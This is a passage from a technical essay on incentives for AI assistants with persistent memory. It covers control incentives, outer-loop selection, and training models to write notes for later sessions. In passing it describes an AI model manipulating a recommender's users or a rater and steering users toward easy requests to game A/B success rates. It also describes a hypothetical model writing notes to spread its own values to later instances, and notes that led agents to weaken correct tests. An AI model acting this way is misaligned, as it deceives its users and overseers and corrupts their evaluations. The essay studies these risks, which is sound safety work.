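Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by changing X. To make this exact, let the agent follow an optimal policy, and let U be its total utility. Now imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still follows from the decision the agent actually made. Call the utility in this imagined case U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what it has observed,

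E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for some d, under every optimal policy.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates an earlier version of the definition with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence it. The lecturer can't influence the reviews of their latest paper either, and those reviews don't affect the test results.

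Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such incentives are possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path of the form

decision → … → X → … → utility

The proof has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to the utility, then changing X makes no difference to the utility. In both cases, the two expected values are equal, so there is no incentive.

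For the other direction, suppose there is a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The best decision is then 1, for a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would be 0. At least one set of numbers therefore produces the incentive.

### One channel and two objectives

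The result of the path test for the assistant's note depends on the assistant's objective. Let X be the context the assistant reads on Tuesday. If the utility is Monday's reward alone, Tuesday's reward is a structure node and no path leads from Tuesday's context to the utility, so no choice of numbers can give the assistant an instrumental control incentive on that context. If the utility is the sum of both days' rewards, a path runs from the note through Tuesday's context to the utility, and the incentive is possible.

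The store and the note's effect on Tuesday are the same in both cases, so the argument for "non-myopic by construction" fails. Building the store connects the write to the next context, but the objective determines whether the path continues from there to the utility.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that recommends posts on social media. The posts influence users' opinions, which in turn affect what users click on. A system that maximizes clicks may therefore have an incentive to change opinions, for example by stirring up emotions that make users more predictable. Carey and colleagues say that designers can do little about the influence of posts on opinions. They can instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. The posts would still influence opinions, but changing opinions would not increase the system's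 reward.

In their MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues apply the same test to training. They show that an agent trained only on the reward for its current step has no control incentive on any later state or reward, while an agent trained in the ordinary way has one on all of them. The steps in the paper all belong to one task, but the same reasoning applies if each step is a session.

### A calculation with two sessions

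Suppose that writing the note lowers Monday's expected reward by 0.1, from 1.0 to 0.9, because the assistant has less time for the bug. The note also raises Tuesday's expected reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. Let γ be the weight on Tuesday's reward in the objective.

| Monday's choice | Monday's reward | Tuesday's reward | Total if γ = 0 | Total if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
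| Write nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

With a weight γ of 0, the best policy is to write nothing. With a γ of 0.9, the best policy is to write the note, which is better than writing nothing by 0.26. In general, writing the note is better when 0.4γ is greater than 0.1, or when γ is above 0.25.

The same figures illustrate the formal definition. With a weight of 0.9, the optimal assistant writes the note and gets 1.71. If Tuesday's context were what it would have been without the note, but Monday still contributed 0.9, the total would be 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35. The totals differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Tuesday's context. With a weight of 0, the optimal assistant writes nothing and gets 1.0. Putting the note into Tuesday's context leaves that total at 1.0, so the assistant has no such incentive.

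An incentive can also be too weak to change behavior. With a weight of 0.1, the optimal assistant still writes nothing, because the note would subtract 0.1 from its total and add only 0.04. But its total would rise from 1.05 to 1.09 if the note appeared in Tuesday's context without that deduction, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that context.

A note is also stronger evidence of non-myopia when the system gives up some of its present reward to improve it, unless something else in the present session makes up for the loss. When writing requires no such sacrifice, as with a kept transcript, an assistant with a weight of 0 may write out of habit.

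### When the user asks for the note

Suppose the user asks the assistant on Monday to save a note about the server, and the assistant earns an extra 0.3 that day for doing so. Its total for Monday is then 1.2 if it writes the note and 1.0 if it writes nothing, so an assistant that gives Tuesday no weight will write the note.

In this case, the path runs from the write to the user's satisfaction and then to Monday's reward, without passing through Tuesday. If the user checks the notes file on Monday evening, the path also passes through the store. Even a completely myopic assistant then has an instrumental control incentive on the store's contents, though not on what Tuesday's session reads. The variable to test is therefore the next context, not the store.

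In MONA, the overseer judges how useful a step looks for later work, and that judgment has the same role as the user's request. Any foresight comes from the overseer, so the model can learn to write useful notes without being rewarded for what happens on Tuesday.

It may also learn to write notes that merely look useful. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgment, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Their method also requires the overseer to judge an action without seeing its results. If the user rated Monday's note on Tuesday evening, after finding out whether it helped, and training used that rating to reward Monday's write, the reward would again depend on the note's effect on Tuesday's session. If the overseer waited for the final outcome and rated the action by it, the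 method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

The assistant could write the same note because the user asked for it or because of the effect the note will have on Tuesday. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a way to tell such reasons apart. On their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were sure to grow anyway. They prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path from decision to outcome to utility, the same kind of path that an instrumental control incentive requires.

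In the example, an experimenter could guarantee that Tuesday goes well by having the database server already running. For an assistant with a weight of 0.9, writing nothing would then be worth 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, compared with 1.71 for writing, so it should stop writing the note. An assistant that writes because the user asked should keep writing it, since Monday's rewards are still 1.2 and 1.0.

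The test can mislead if the guarantee also changes something else. Ward and colleagues describe GPT-4 translating French instructions for making an explosive, then refusing when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more suspicious, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. Similarly, an assistant might leave out the note about the server because its instructions discourage redundant notes, even if it had never intended the note to affect what happened on Tuesday.

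### Limits of the path test

The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but Tuesday's action is a decision too. To use the theorem, an analyst has to assume a policy for Tuesday, and the answer can depend on the policy chosen. The table assumes that Tuesday's session follows the note. If it ignores notes, Tuesday's reward is 0.5 either way, and writing loses 0.1 at any weight. If Monday's session never writes anything, Tuesday's session gains nothing by checking for notes. A system could therefore settle into neither writing nor reading notes, even though doing both would earn more reward.

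Another approach Everitt and colleagues mention is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. This can reveal incentives that an analysis of Monday's write alone would miss, for example when an outer loop selects policies by their results over many sessions.

A path also shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers in the model, though no numbers can produce it without a path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and requires the analyst to know which variables affect which.

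One quantity the diagram leaves out is the probability that the system retrieves a stored memory for a given request. Behnam and Wang prove that the memory's effect on the request is this probability multiplied by its effect once retrieved. The calculation above assumed that the harness always loads the note. If it loads the note with probability p, writing the note is worthwhile at a weight of 0.9 only if 0.9 × 0.4 × p is greater than 0.1, so p must be above about 0.28.

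The effect of a memory once it is retrieved may be hard to measure. Behnam and Wang found that this effect could not be estimated from ordinary use for 54 percent of the memories that the questions required on one benchmark for long-term memory, and 67 percent on another. If a system never retrieves a memory, no one can tell from its records whether the memory would have helped.

Carey and colleagues also warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, training that gives no weight to what happens on Tuesday but rewards thorough documentation on Monday may well produce the same notes as training that rewards Tuesday's success.

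Influence diagrams also leave out reasons for action that don't involve cause and effect. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that even an agent that places no value on future rewards may have such reasons to act non-myopically. One is the belief that stopped an agent from pressing the button, that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. An assistant that believes this about yesterday's session might write a note today. The path test finds no incentive here, because today's note can't affect yesterday. Training that rewards each session only for its own results would discourage this habit, since each note reduces that session's reward by 0.1 and earns it nothing in return.

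### Goals that training did not reward

The most important limit of an instrumental control incentive is that it describes an optimal agent with a given utility. A trained model may be far from optimal, or it may have learned to pursue something other than that utility. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and argues that an incentive has no effect on behavior unless it enters the agent's decision problem. For a frozen assistant working for a customer, there may be no program that calculates Tuesday's reward.

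Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that learned the wrong goal in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and collecting it earned the reward. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level. By the test of guaranteeing the outcome, getting the coin wasn't the reason for its behavior. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. A diagram of the first agent's training would correctly show an incentive to get the coin, but not what the agent had learned to pursue.

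A model could come to care about later sessions even if training gave them no weight. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a model whose developers have given it a "character" might pursue plans that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical model that writes a note to persuade later instances to support a cause it favors.

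An analyst could draw a second diagram for such a model, with the model's own goal as the utility, and the path from the note to the utility would then be complete. The claim about construction would still fail, because the goal completes the path and the memory store doesn't supply that goal. But the complete path means that developers can't establish that a model is myopic from a myopic training objective alone. They also need evidence from its behavior, such as whether it keeps writing notes when the notes no longer have any effect.

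### Removing the credit for one path

Giving later sessions a weight of 0 removes the incentive, but it also removes credit for later benefits that developers want, such as clean code. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more selective method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. A memory store might also qualify, since it is hard to specify what good notes contain, and a system with a reason to do so could fill the store with instructions to itself.

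A path-specific objective gives an action credit for all its effects except those that pass through the delicate part. To define it, the designers choose a default action, such as writing nothing. They then score an action a by

U(a, Z_default)

where Z is the delicate part. The action has its usual effects on everything else, but Z takes the values it would have had under the default action.

Applied to the table with a weight of 0.9, this objective scores the note as though Tuesday's session had to start without it. Writing gets 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, and writing nothing gets 1.45, so the best policy is to write nothing. Suppose the assistant could also tidy the project's code on Monday, which would lower Monday's reward by 0.1 and raise Tuesday's by 0.3. Tidying gains 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17 and remains worthwhile, because its benefit doesn't pass through the notes file. But if the assistant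 put its note in a code comment, it would get full credit for the note, so the designers would have to count comments as part of the delicate state too.

An agent trained this way can still respond to the delicate part. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one. Similarly, the coding assistant would still use a note that a developer had left, but it would have no incentive to write one for its own later use.

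Designers can't usually measure a path-specific effect by experiment if it extends over more than one step. With a single note and a single later session, an experimenter could delete the note before that session. Over three days, though, tidier code on Monday may help on Wednesday directly, and it may also change the notes the assistant writes on Tuesday, which affect Wednesday too. To count only the direct effect, the experimenter needs Wednesday's result with tidy code but with the notes the assistant would have written if the code had stayed untidy. A simulation can run the week both ways and swap the notes, but in a real project the week happens only once.

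Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate part would have looked like. Designers can simulate how it would develop under a default policy they trust, apply a rule for how it usually changes, or keep it fixed at its starting state. For a memory store, the last option means scoring Tuesday's work as if the notes file had not changed since Monday morning. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, because that would bring the incentive back.

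### Side effects through the store

The definition of an instrumental control incentive is meant to exclude side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a man sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys a neighbor's car. He has no instrumental control incentive on the car because he gains nothing from its loss.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt saw this problem in a simulated system that recommended articles. Users became more interested in the topics the system showed them, and the researchers treated these preferences as delicate. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely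 to do harm.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) responds to such cases by defining an incentive to influence more broadly, to include some effects that others would call accidental side effects of optimization. More memory systems would probably have incentives under that definition. But it would blur the difference that matters for myopia, between a system that writes notes in order to change later sessions and one that changes later sessions while doing something else.

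Both kinds of influence matter for safety, and memory stores are often unstable in this sense. A model that rewrites its lessons after every task can damage them even when it gains nothing by doing so. A note that was accurate when the assistant wrote it can also do harm in a session where it doesn't apply. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that notes from legitimate repairs of outdated tests later led agents to weaken correct tests.

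## How outer training loops can reward effects on later sessions

A developer can train several versions of an assistant with an objective that gives later sessions no weight, then choose among them by how well they do over a month of work. The objective gives the assistant no incentive to write notes for later sessions, but the developer's choice can still favor a version that writes them. Much of AI development has this nested structure, in which an inner loop adjusts each learner and an outer loop adjusts or selects learners based on the inner loop's results. If the outer loop responds to effects that the inner objective leaves out, it can restore the incentive to produce them.

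### Learners that change their own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, if developers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can score higher by predicting better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

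Some shifts have causes outside the system, as when a crash-prediction program trained on summer data does badly on snowy roads. Some shifts that a system causes are welcome. A collision alarm makes its own predictions false whenever a driver brakes in time, and the assistant's note about the database server changes Tuesday's context in a way the developer wants.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner that is too small, trained too briefly or unlucky may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, so the absence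 of a behavior doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. The researchers therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

When Tuesday's reward has a weight of 0, there is no incentive under the formal test, because Monday's reward is then the whole utility. Krueger and colleagues would say that there is an incentive, since the assistant's note raises reward over the two days, but that it is hidden from a learner that counts only Monday's reward. Their terms are useful here because a developer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training procedure without changing the objective.

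### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. In the test, the agent's opponent is its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

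Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore always defect. But an agent that always defects gets −1/2 every time after the first step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Each cooperative choice costs 1/2 now and adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that cooperates a fraction p of the time averages

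−1/2 + p/2

in the long run. If the agent gave the next reward a weight γ, cooperating would be worthwhile for any γ above 1/2.

The previous action works as a one-bit memory. The agent sets the bit with its output, and the bit affects the reward for its next action. Unlike the cart with one bit of memory, this agent can't observe the bit, so cooperating increases the next reward without giving the agent any information.

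A learner trained to count only present reward passes the test if it mostly defects. Cooperation counts as a failure because the agent gives up reward now for reward later, as it also does when it refuses to press the button with the delayed penalty.

A companion test uses prediction instead of rewards. The learner guesses two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step and therefore easy to predict. Guessing above 0.5 adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

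### Selection from a population

Plain learners passed both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no weight on future rewards, and it almost never settled on cooperation.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The inner loop stayed the same and still counted only present reward. With this outer loop and a large population, many learners cooperated. This failure was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give selection more chances to copy it.

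The ranking used only the reward on the last step of each interval, but that reward depends partly on the learner's action on the previous step. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability p has an expected score of −1/2 + p/2, so selection favors a higher p. Selection can reward this effect because it compares whole learners, whose scores reflect their own earlier actions, while the inner loop compares two actions at one step, when earlier actions are already fixed.

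To check that the longer horizon mattered, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

The policy in these experiments is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. It can't represent the next step, let alone plan for it. Selection can therefore produce behavior that gives up present reward for later reward in a system with no foresight and no goal of its own. Non-myopic behavior in a language model after selection doesn't by itself show that the model cares about later sessions.

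### Cooperation without a longer horizon

Population-based training also produced cooperation when it selected learners after every step, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to receive more reward.

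In a population of five learners that always cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and selection copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because its environment still has a cooperative past, but the original defector falls to −1/2. Selection replaces the original with a copy of the newer defector, so there are still two defectors. Both then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so selection starts copying cooperators. Defectors don't take over the population because defecting benefits a learner for only one step.

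The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. When future rewards have no weight, the estimate is just the average reward the action has earned. If the previous action were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly gets the rewards for repeating, which are −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

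In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that acted at random 10 percent of the time kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Its estimated values for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. The rewards suggest why this cooperation can last. When the estimate for defecting is slightly higher, the agent defects and earns 1/2 once, then −1/2 for each further defection, until that estimate falls below the one for cooperating. In the runs where the agent learned to defect, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

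This failure was less common than three runs in five suggests. It occurred in 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, which includes those five, and the researchers had to set the starting conditions to produce it. They gave the agent one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting, and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. However, the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The experiment is good evidence that a learner that gives no weight to the future can behave non-myopically, but not that it usually will.

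A similar mistake is possible with notes. An assistant that tends to write careful notes will tend to start its sessions with careful notes from earlier ones. If training simply compares the average reward of sessions in which the assistant wrote a note with the average of those in which it didn't, it may credit the new note with the benefit of the earlier notes. It could then encourage note-writing even though each note lowers the reward of the session in which it is written. A training program can avoid this by comparing several attempts that start from the same memory store.

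### Rotating learners among environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping, where "context" means the learner's environment, not the text a model reads. The program runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up a reward of 1/2, but the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's rank.

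In both tests, rotation reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen in plain learners. With rotation, none of the 30 Q-learning runs failed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The method did not work in a simulated news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often, so some drift in readers' interests and in the mix of readers was inevitable. Population-based training, which selected recommenders by accuracy, made them accurate sooner but also made this drift faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training when recommenders were right more than 60 percent of the time, and less when they were right less often. Apparently only fairly good predictors could exploit the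 drift.

Rotating the recommenders had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when that training wasn't used. Krueger and colleagues believe that the method doesn't suit this environment, because copies of the environment grow apart and the best behavior in one may be wrong in another. A developer could similarly have each version of an assistant work from notes that another version wrote, so that no version gains from its own notes. But memory stores also grow apart, and after six months two customers' stores may have so little in common that the swap mainly measures how well an assistant works with unfamiliar notes.

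### The same test for a language model

The past-self game compares learning algorithms, and it is harder to apply to an already trained language model because the experimenter has to convey the goal to the model. The experimenter can explain the rewards in a prompt, but the model's choices may then depend on the wording. The alternative is to train the model further on the game with no weight on future rewards. This is closer to the original test, and persistent cooperation would be more worrying than with a prompt, because the training should discourage it.

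In either case, a model that cooperates may only be imitating cooperative text. Human writing includes many examples of people cooperating with their future selves and many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. The model's training data may even describe this test, and the model may recognize it. Models also tend to repeat what their context shows them, including a transcript of earlier moves. A model could therefore cooperate many times in a row even if the next reward has no effect on its choices.

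An experimenter can make imitation less likely by making the game less like familiar text, for example by using an invented language. Comparing the result with a version in which cooperating brings no later benefit would also help. If the model cooperates just as often in that version, the later reward doesn't explain its behavior. If it cooperates less, the reward evidently matters, though the model might still be imitating a character who pays attention to rewards.

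### Choosing prompts and memory designs

Developers of memory systems run outer loops all the time, often without calling them that. The simplest outer loop is choosing between prompts. Suppose one prompt tells the coding assistant to end each session with a note, and another doesn't mention notes. With the rewards from the earlier two-day calculation, a developer who tests single sessions with an empty store will prefer the prompt without notes, by 1.0 to 0.9. A developer who averages over both days will prefer the prompt with notes, by 0.9 to 0.75. The model's weights and training objective are the same in both cases.

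Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, deliberately built an outer loop that rewards effects on later sessions. In their system, ALMA, GPT-5 writes memory designs as code, including the rules for updating the store and retrieving from it. To test a design, ALMA has an agent fill the store by working through a set of tasks, without scoring its success. The agent then attempts other tasks with the store held fixed, and the share it completes is the design's score. This is the reverse of a myopic objective, because only performance on the later tasks counts. Designs with higher scores are more likely to become starting points for new ones.

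The search tried 43 designs for each of four text-based environments. These are the average success rates of the best designs on new tasks:

| Model in the agent | No memory (%) | Best human-made design (%) | ALMA's designs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, also used in the search | 6.1 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.1 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

The agent's model was frozen throughout, so the search gave it no new goals. The search selected the code that decides what to keep and what to bring back, based on its effect on later tasks. As a result, the system writes notes that help with later tasks because its code was selected for that effect, even if the model has no preference about them. Xiong and colleagues warn that a learned component can depart from what people intended while still scoring well. They ran the designs in isolated environments and had people check them for harmful features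 such as prompt injection, text that inserts unwanted instructions into a model's context.

The measure an outer loop selects for also affects what a system stores. In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) evolved memory programs for answering questions about past conversations. One search selected for accuracy alone, and its program for the benchmark LongMemEval had a language model write notes on every session. It answered 77 percent of questions correctly and cost $52.84 per thousand questions. A second search selected for both accuracy and low cost, and its program kept the raw conversations and made no model calls when storing them. It answered 72.25 percent correctly and cost $5.76 per thousand. The researchers caution that results can vary between runs of the search.

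In both experiments, the researchers fixed the tasks in advance, so the memory could not influence which tasks came later. Selection could reward a memory for holding useful information, but not for causing easier tasks to come next.

Selection among a few hand-written prompts is also much weaker than repeated copying in a population of a thousand learners. Picking the best of eight prompts provides at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no choices. But engineers, and GPT-5 in ALMA, read the records of earlier failures and propose changes that should help, rather than varying prompts at random, so a few choices can have a large effect.

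### Choosing model versions by live results

When developers choose between model versions by their results with real users, each version partly determines the later requests it is judged on, because users respond to what it does. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) analyzes A/B tests of this kind, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two models and compares the outcomes.

In Li's hypothetical example, both models write usable drafts for 90 percent of routine emails. For difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it a difficult email next. On the second request, eight-ninths of its remaining users ask for something difficult, compared with one-ninth of the old model's. Across all second requests, the old model succeeds 83.3 percent of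 the time and the new one 72.2 percent, so the A/B test favors the old model even though it is no better at routine emails and much worse at difficult ones.

Li separates this difference into two parts. On the requests that the old model's users sent, the new model would have done 4.4 points better. The shift toward harder requests takes away 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind after rounding. Li points out that a model can also raise its success rate by steering users toward requests it handles well, for example by suggesting an easy follow-up. If a company keeps choosing versions by their overall success rate, its outer loop rewards this steering, whether or not training did.

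A memory store could make such steering last longer. Suppose one version of the coding assistant tends to record that large changes to a project went badly, so it advises against them in later sessions. The developer stops asking for large changes, and the success rate rises. This could happen even if no one intended it and the notes were true.

Replaying the same requests to both versions prevents either from scoring higher because it received easier ones. If both versions also read the same stored notes, the comparison leaves out the benefit of writing better notes. If each version instead starts with an empty store and writes its own notes as it works through the requests, the comparison includes the notes' usefulness to later sessions but not their effect on what people ask for.

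## Training models to write notes that help in later sessions

Besides choosing among prompts and memory designs, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, a developer can train the model to write better notes. Training requires scoring the notes, but nobody can tell how useful a note is until a later session. Even then the result is hard to interpret, because the next request may be unrelated to the note, the system may not retrieve it, or the assistant may fail for some other reason.

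Some researchers reward the model based on the result of a later use of its notes. Others score the notes as soon as the model has written them. This choice determines whether training gives the model an incentive to shape later contexts.

### Credit for one note from two later sessions

Suppose a training program runs the same Monday session four times from the same memory store, and follows each run with fixed tasks on Tuesday and Wednesday. In two of the runs, the coding assistant writes its note about the database server, which lowers its Monday reward by 0.1. All three days count equally.

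| Run | Note? | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total | Total minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | +0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | −0.05 |
| C | No | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | +0.05 |
| D | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.95 |

Most of the systems described below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. (It also divides each difference by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.)

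A single run can be misleading. In run B, the assistant wrote the note but failed on Wednesday because that day's bug was hard. In run C, it wrote no note but still succeeded on Tuesday because it found out about the server again. Based on these two runs alone, the note looks slightly harmful. Across all four runs, those with the note average +0.45 and those without it average −0.45, so training makes the assistant more likely to write the note. If the program counted only Monday's reward, the averages would be −0.05 and +0.05, and training would make the assistant less likely to write it.

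The credit is also crude, because everything the assistant did on Monday in run A gets the same +0.95, including any useless second note it wrote.

### Answers to later questions

In Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, the later use is a set of questions. A model reads a long text in pieces, such as a series of conversations or the parts of a book, and after each piece it can insert, update or delete entries in a memory store. After the last piece, a fixed search program looks up entries for each question, and a frozen model answers from them. The reward for the memory commands at step t is

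r(t) = r₁ + r₂(t) + 0.05·r₃ + 0.1·r₄(t)

where r₁ is the score on the questions and r₂(t) is the share of the step's commands that ran without error. The third term, r₃, rewards a short store: it is 1 minus the store's length divided by the text's length. The last, r₄(t), is the share of the step's commands that another language model judged valid. (The paper gives the last weight as 1 in one place, but its comparison of different weights lists the main result under 0.1.)

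Every step in a text gets the same r₁, so a useful entry and a useless one get equal credit for a correct answer, as in run A.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 562 texts with questions. Its average validation score rose from 0.389 to 0.642, compared with 0.517 for GPT-4.1-mini using the same memory tools. Its average store roughly doubled, from 3,900 to 7,900 tokens, so it learned partly to save more. Training also rewarded the model for keeping its store short, and this reward could easily undo what it had learned. When the researchers raised the reward's weight from 0.05 to 0.2, the store for one classification task shrank from 6,500 to 800 tokens, and the score on that task fell from 0.658 to 0.176.

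### A match with a reference store

In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) score notes directly, one session at a time, because they see two problems with rewards based on later performance. The model that answers questions may get one wrong even when the notes are good, and a set of questions can't always cover every note.

One way to train a model to manage memory is to compare its notes with correct ones. This requires conversations for which the right notes are already known, so a language model invents them in reverse order. It makes up a person, then events in the person's life, then the changes each event should make to the memory store, and finally a conversation that mentions the events. During training, the memory manager starts with the store as it should be before the conversation, reads the conversation, and edits the store. A program then compares the result with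 the store as it should be afterward.

The program pairs new entries with reference entries that are close in meaning, and scores each pair by the share of the reference entry's keywords that the new entry contains. For example, suppose the reference has two new entries and the model wrote three. One matches fully and scores 1. Another says that the tests need a Redis server but leaves out that the server must be local, so it scores 0.5. The third matches nothing. The total is 1.5, which gives a precision P of 1.5/3 = 0.5 and a recall R of 1.5/2 = 0.75. The program combines them as

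F = 2PR / (P + R)

which is 0.6 here. F makes up 80 percent of the reward. The rest checks that the model followed the required format and looked up the relevant old entries.

Training improved what the reward measures more than it improved later answers. On HaluMem, a benchmark for memory systems, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for extracting information rose from 68.02 to 80.65, while its score for answering questions rose from 62.50 to 66.43. Its score on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, rose from 71.04 to 75.13. The notes therefore became more useful, even though the reward didn't take their later use into account.

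The results don't show that a reference store is a better training signal than later questions. Zhang and colleagues compare their system with Memory-R1, which learned from answers to questions and scored 62.34 on LoCoMo. But their system scored about 70 before training, so most of the gap comes from something other than the training signal.

### The result of a long task

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) give agents a command line, which they can use to save anything in ordinary files, but no special memory tools. A task may not fit in a single context, so the harness periodically replaces the context, and the model must update a short continuation file before each replacement. All the files last until the end of the task.

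The agents repair software, answer research questions with a search tool, improve machine-learning programs, and shop. A shopping task consists of six purchases that depend on one another, and the harness clears the transcript after each purchase, so one training episode contains six sessions.

Training uses the ordinary sum of present and later rewards, taken over the whole task, and adjusts each response according to how well the task went afterwards. This includes responses that write files, down to the words in the file. The researchers trained one model with 4 billion weights and one with 9 billion. These are the smaller model's results on 512 test tasks:

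| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.4 |
| Trained without credit for memory actions | 21.1 |
| Trained with only the continuation file | 41.8 |
| Trained with full credit and all files | 54.4 |

The second row suggests that nearly all the improvement depends on credit for memory actions, but this is probably an overestimate. A single command can both save a file and do part of the task, so withholding credit may also have kept the model from learning parts of the task itself. Altering the notes after training tests their contribution more directly, and the trained model evidently depends on what its files contain. Average success fell by 14.1 points when Luo and colleagues blanked the saved files at the first change of context, and by 11.5 points when they swapped in files from a different task.

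The model also learned to take notes that weren't required. The share of episodes in which it saved, retrieved and used information beyond the continuation file rose from 8.0 percent early in training to 20.9 percent in the last quarter.

### Success on other tasks

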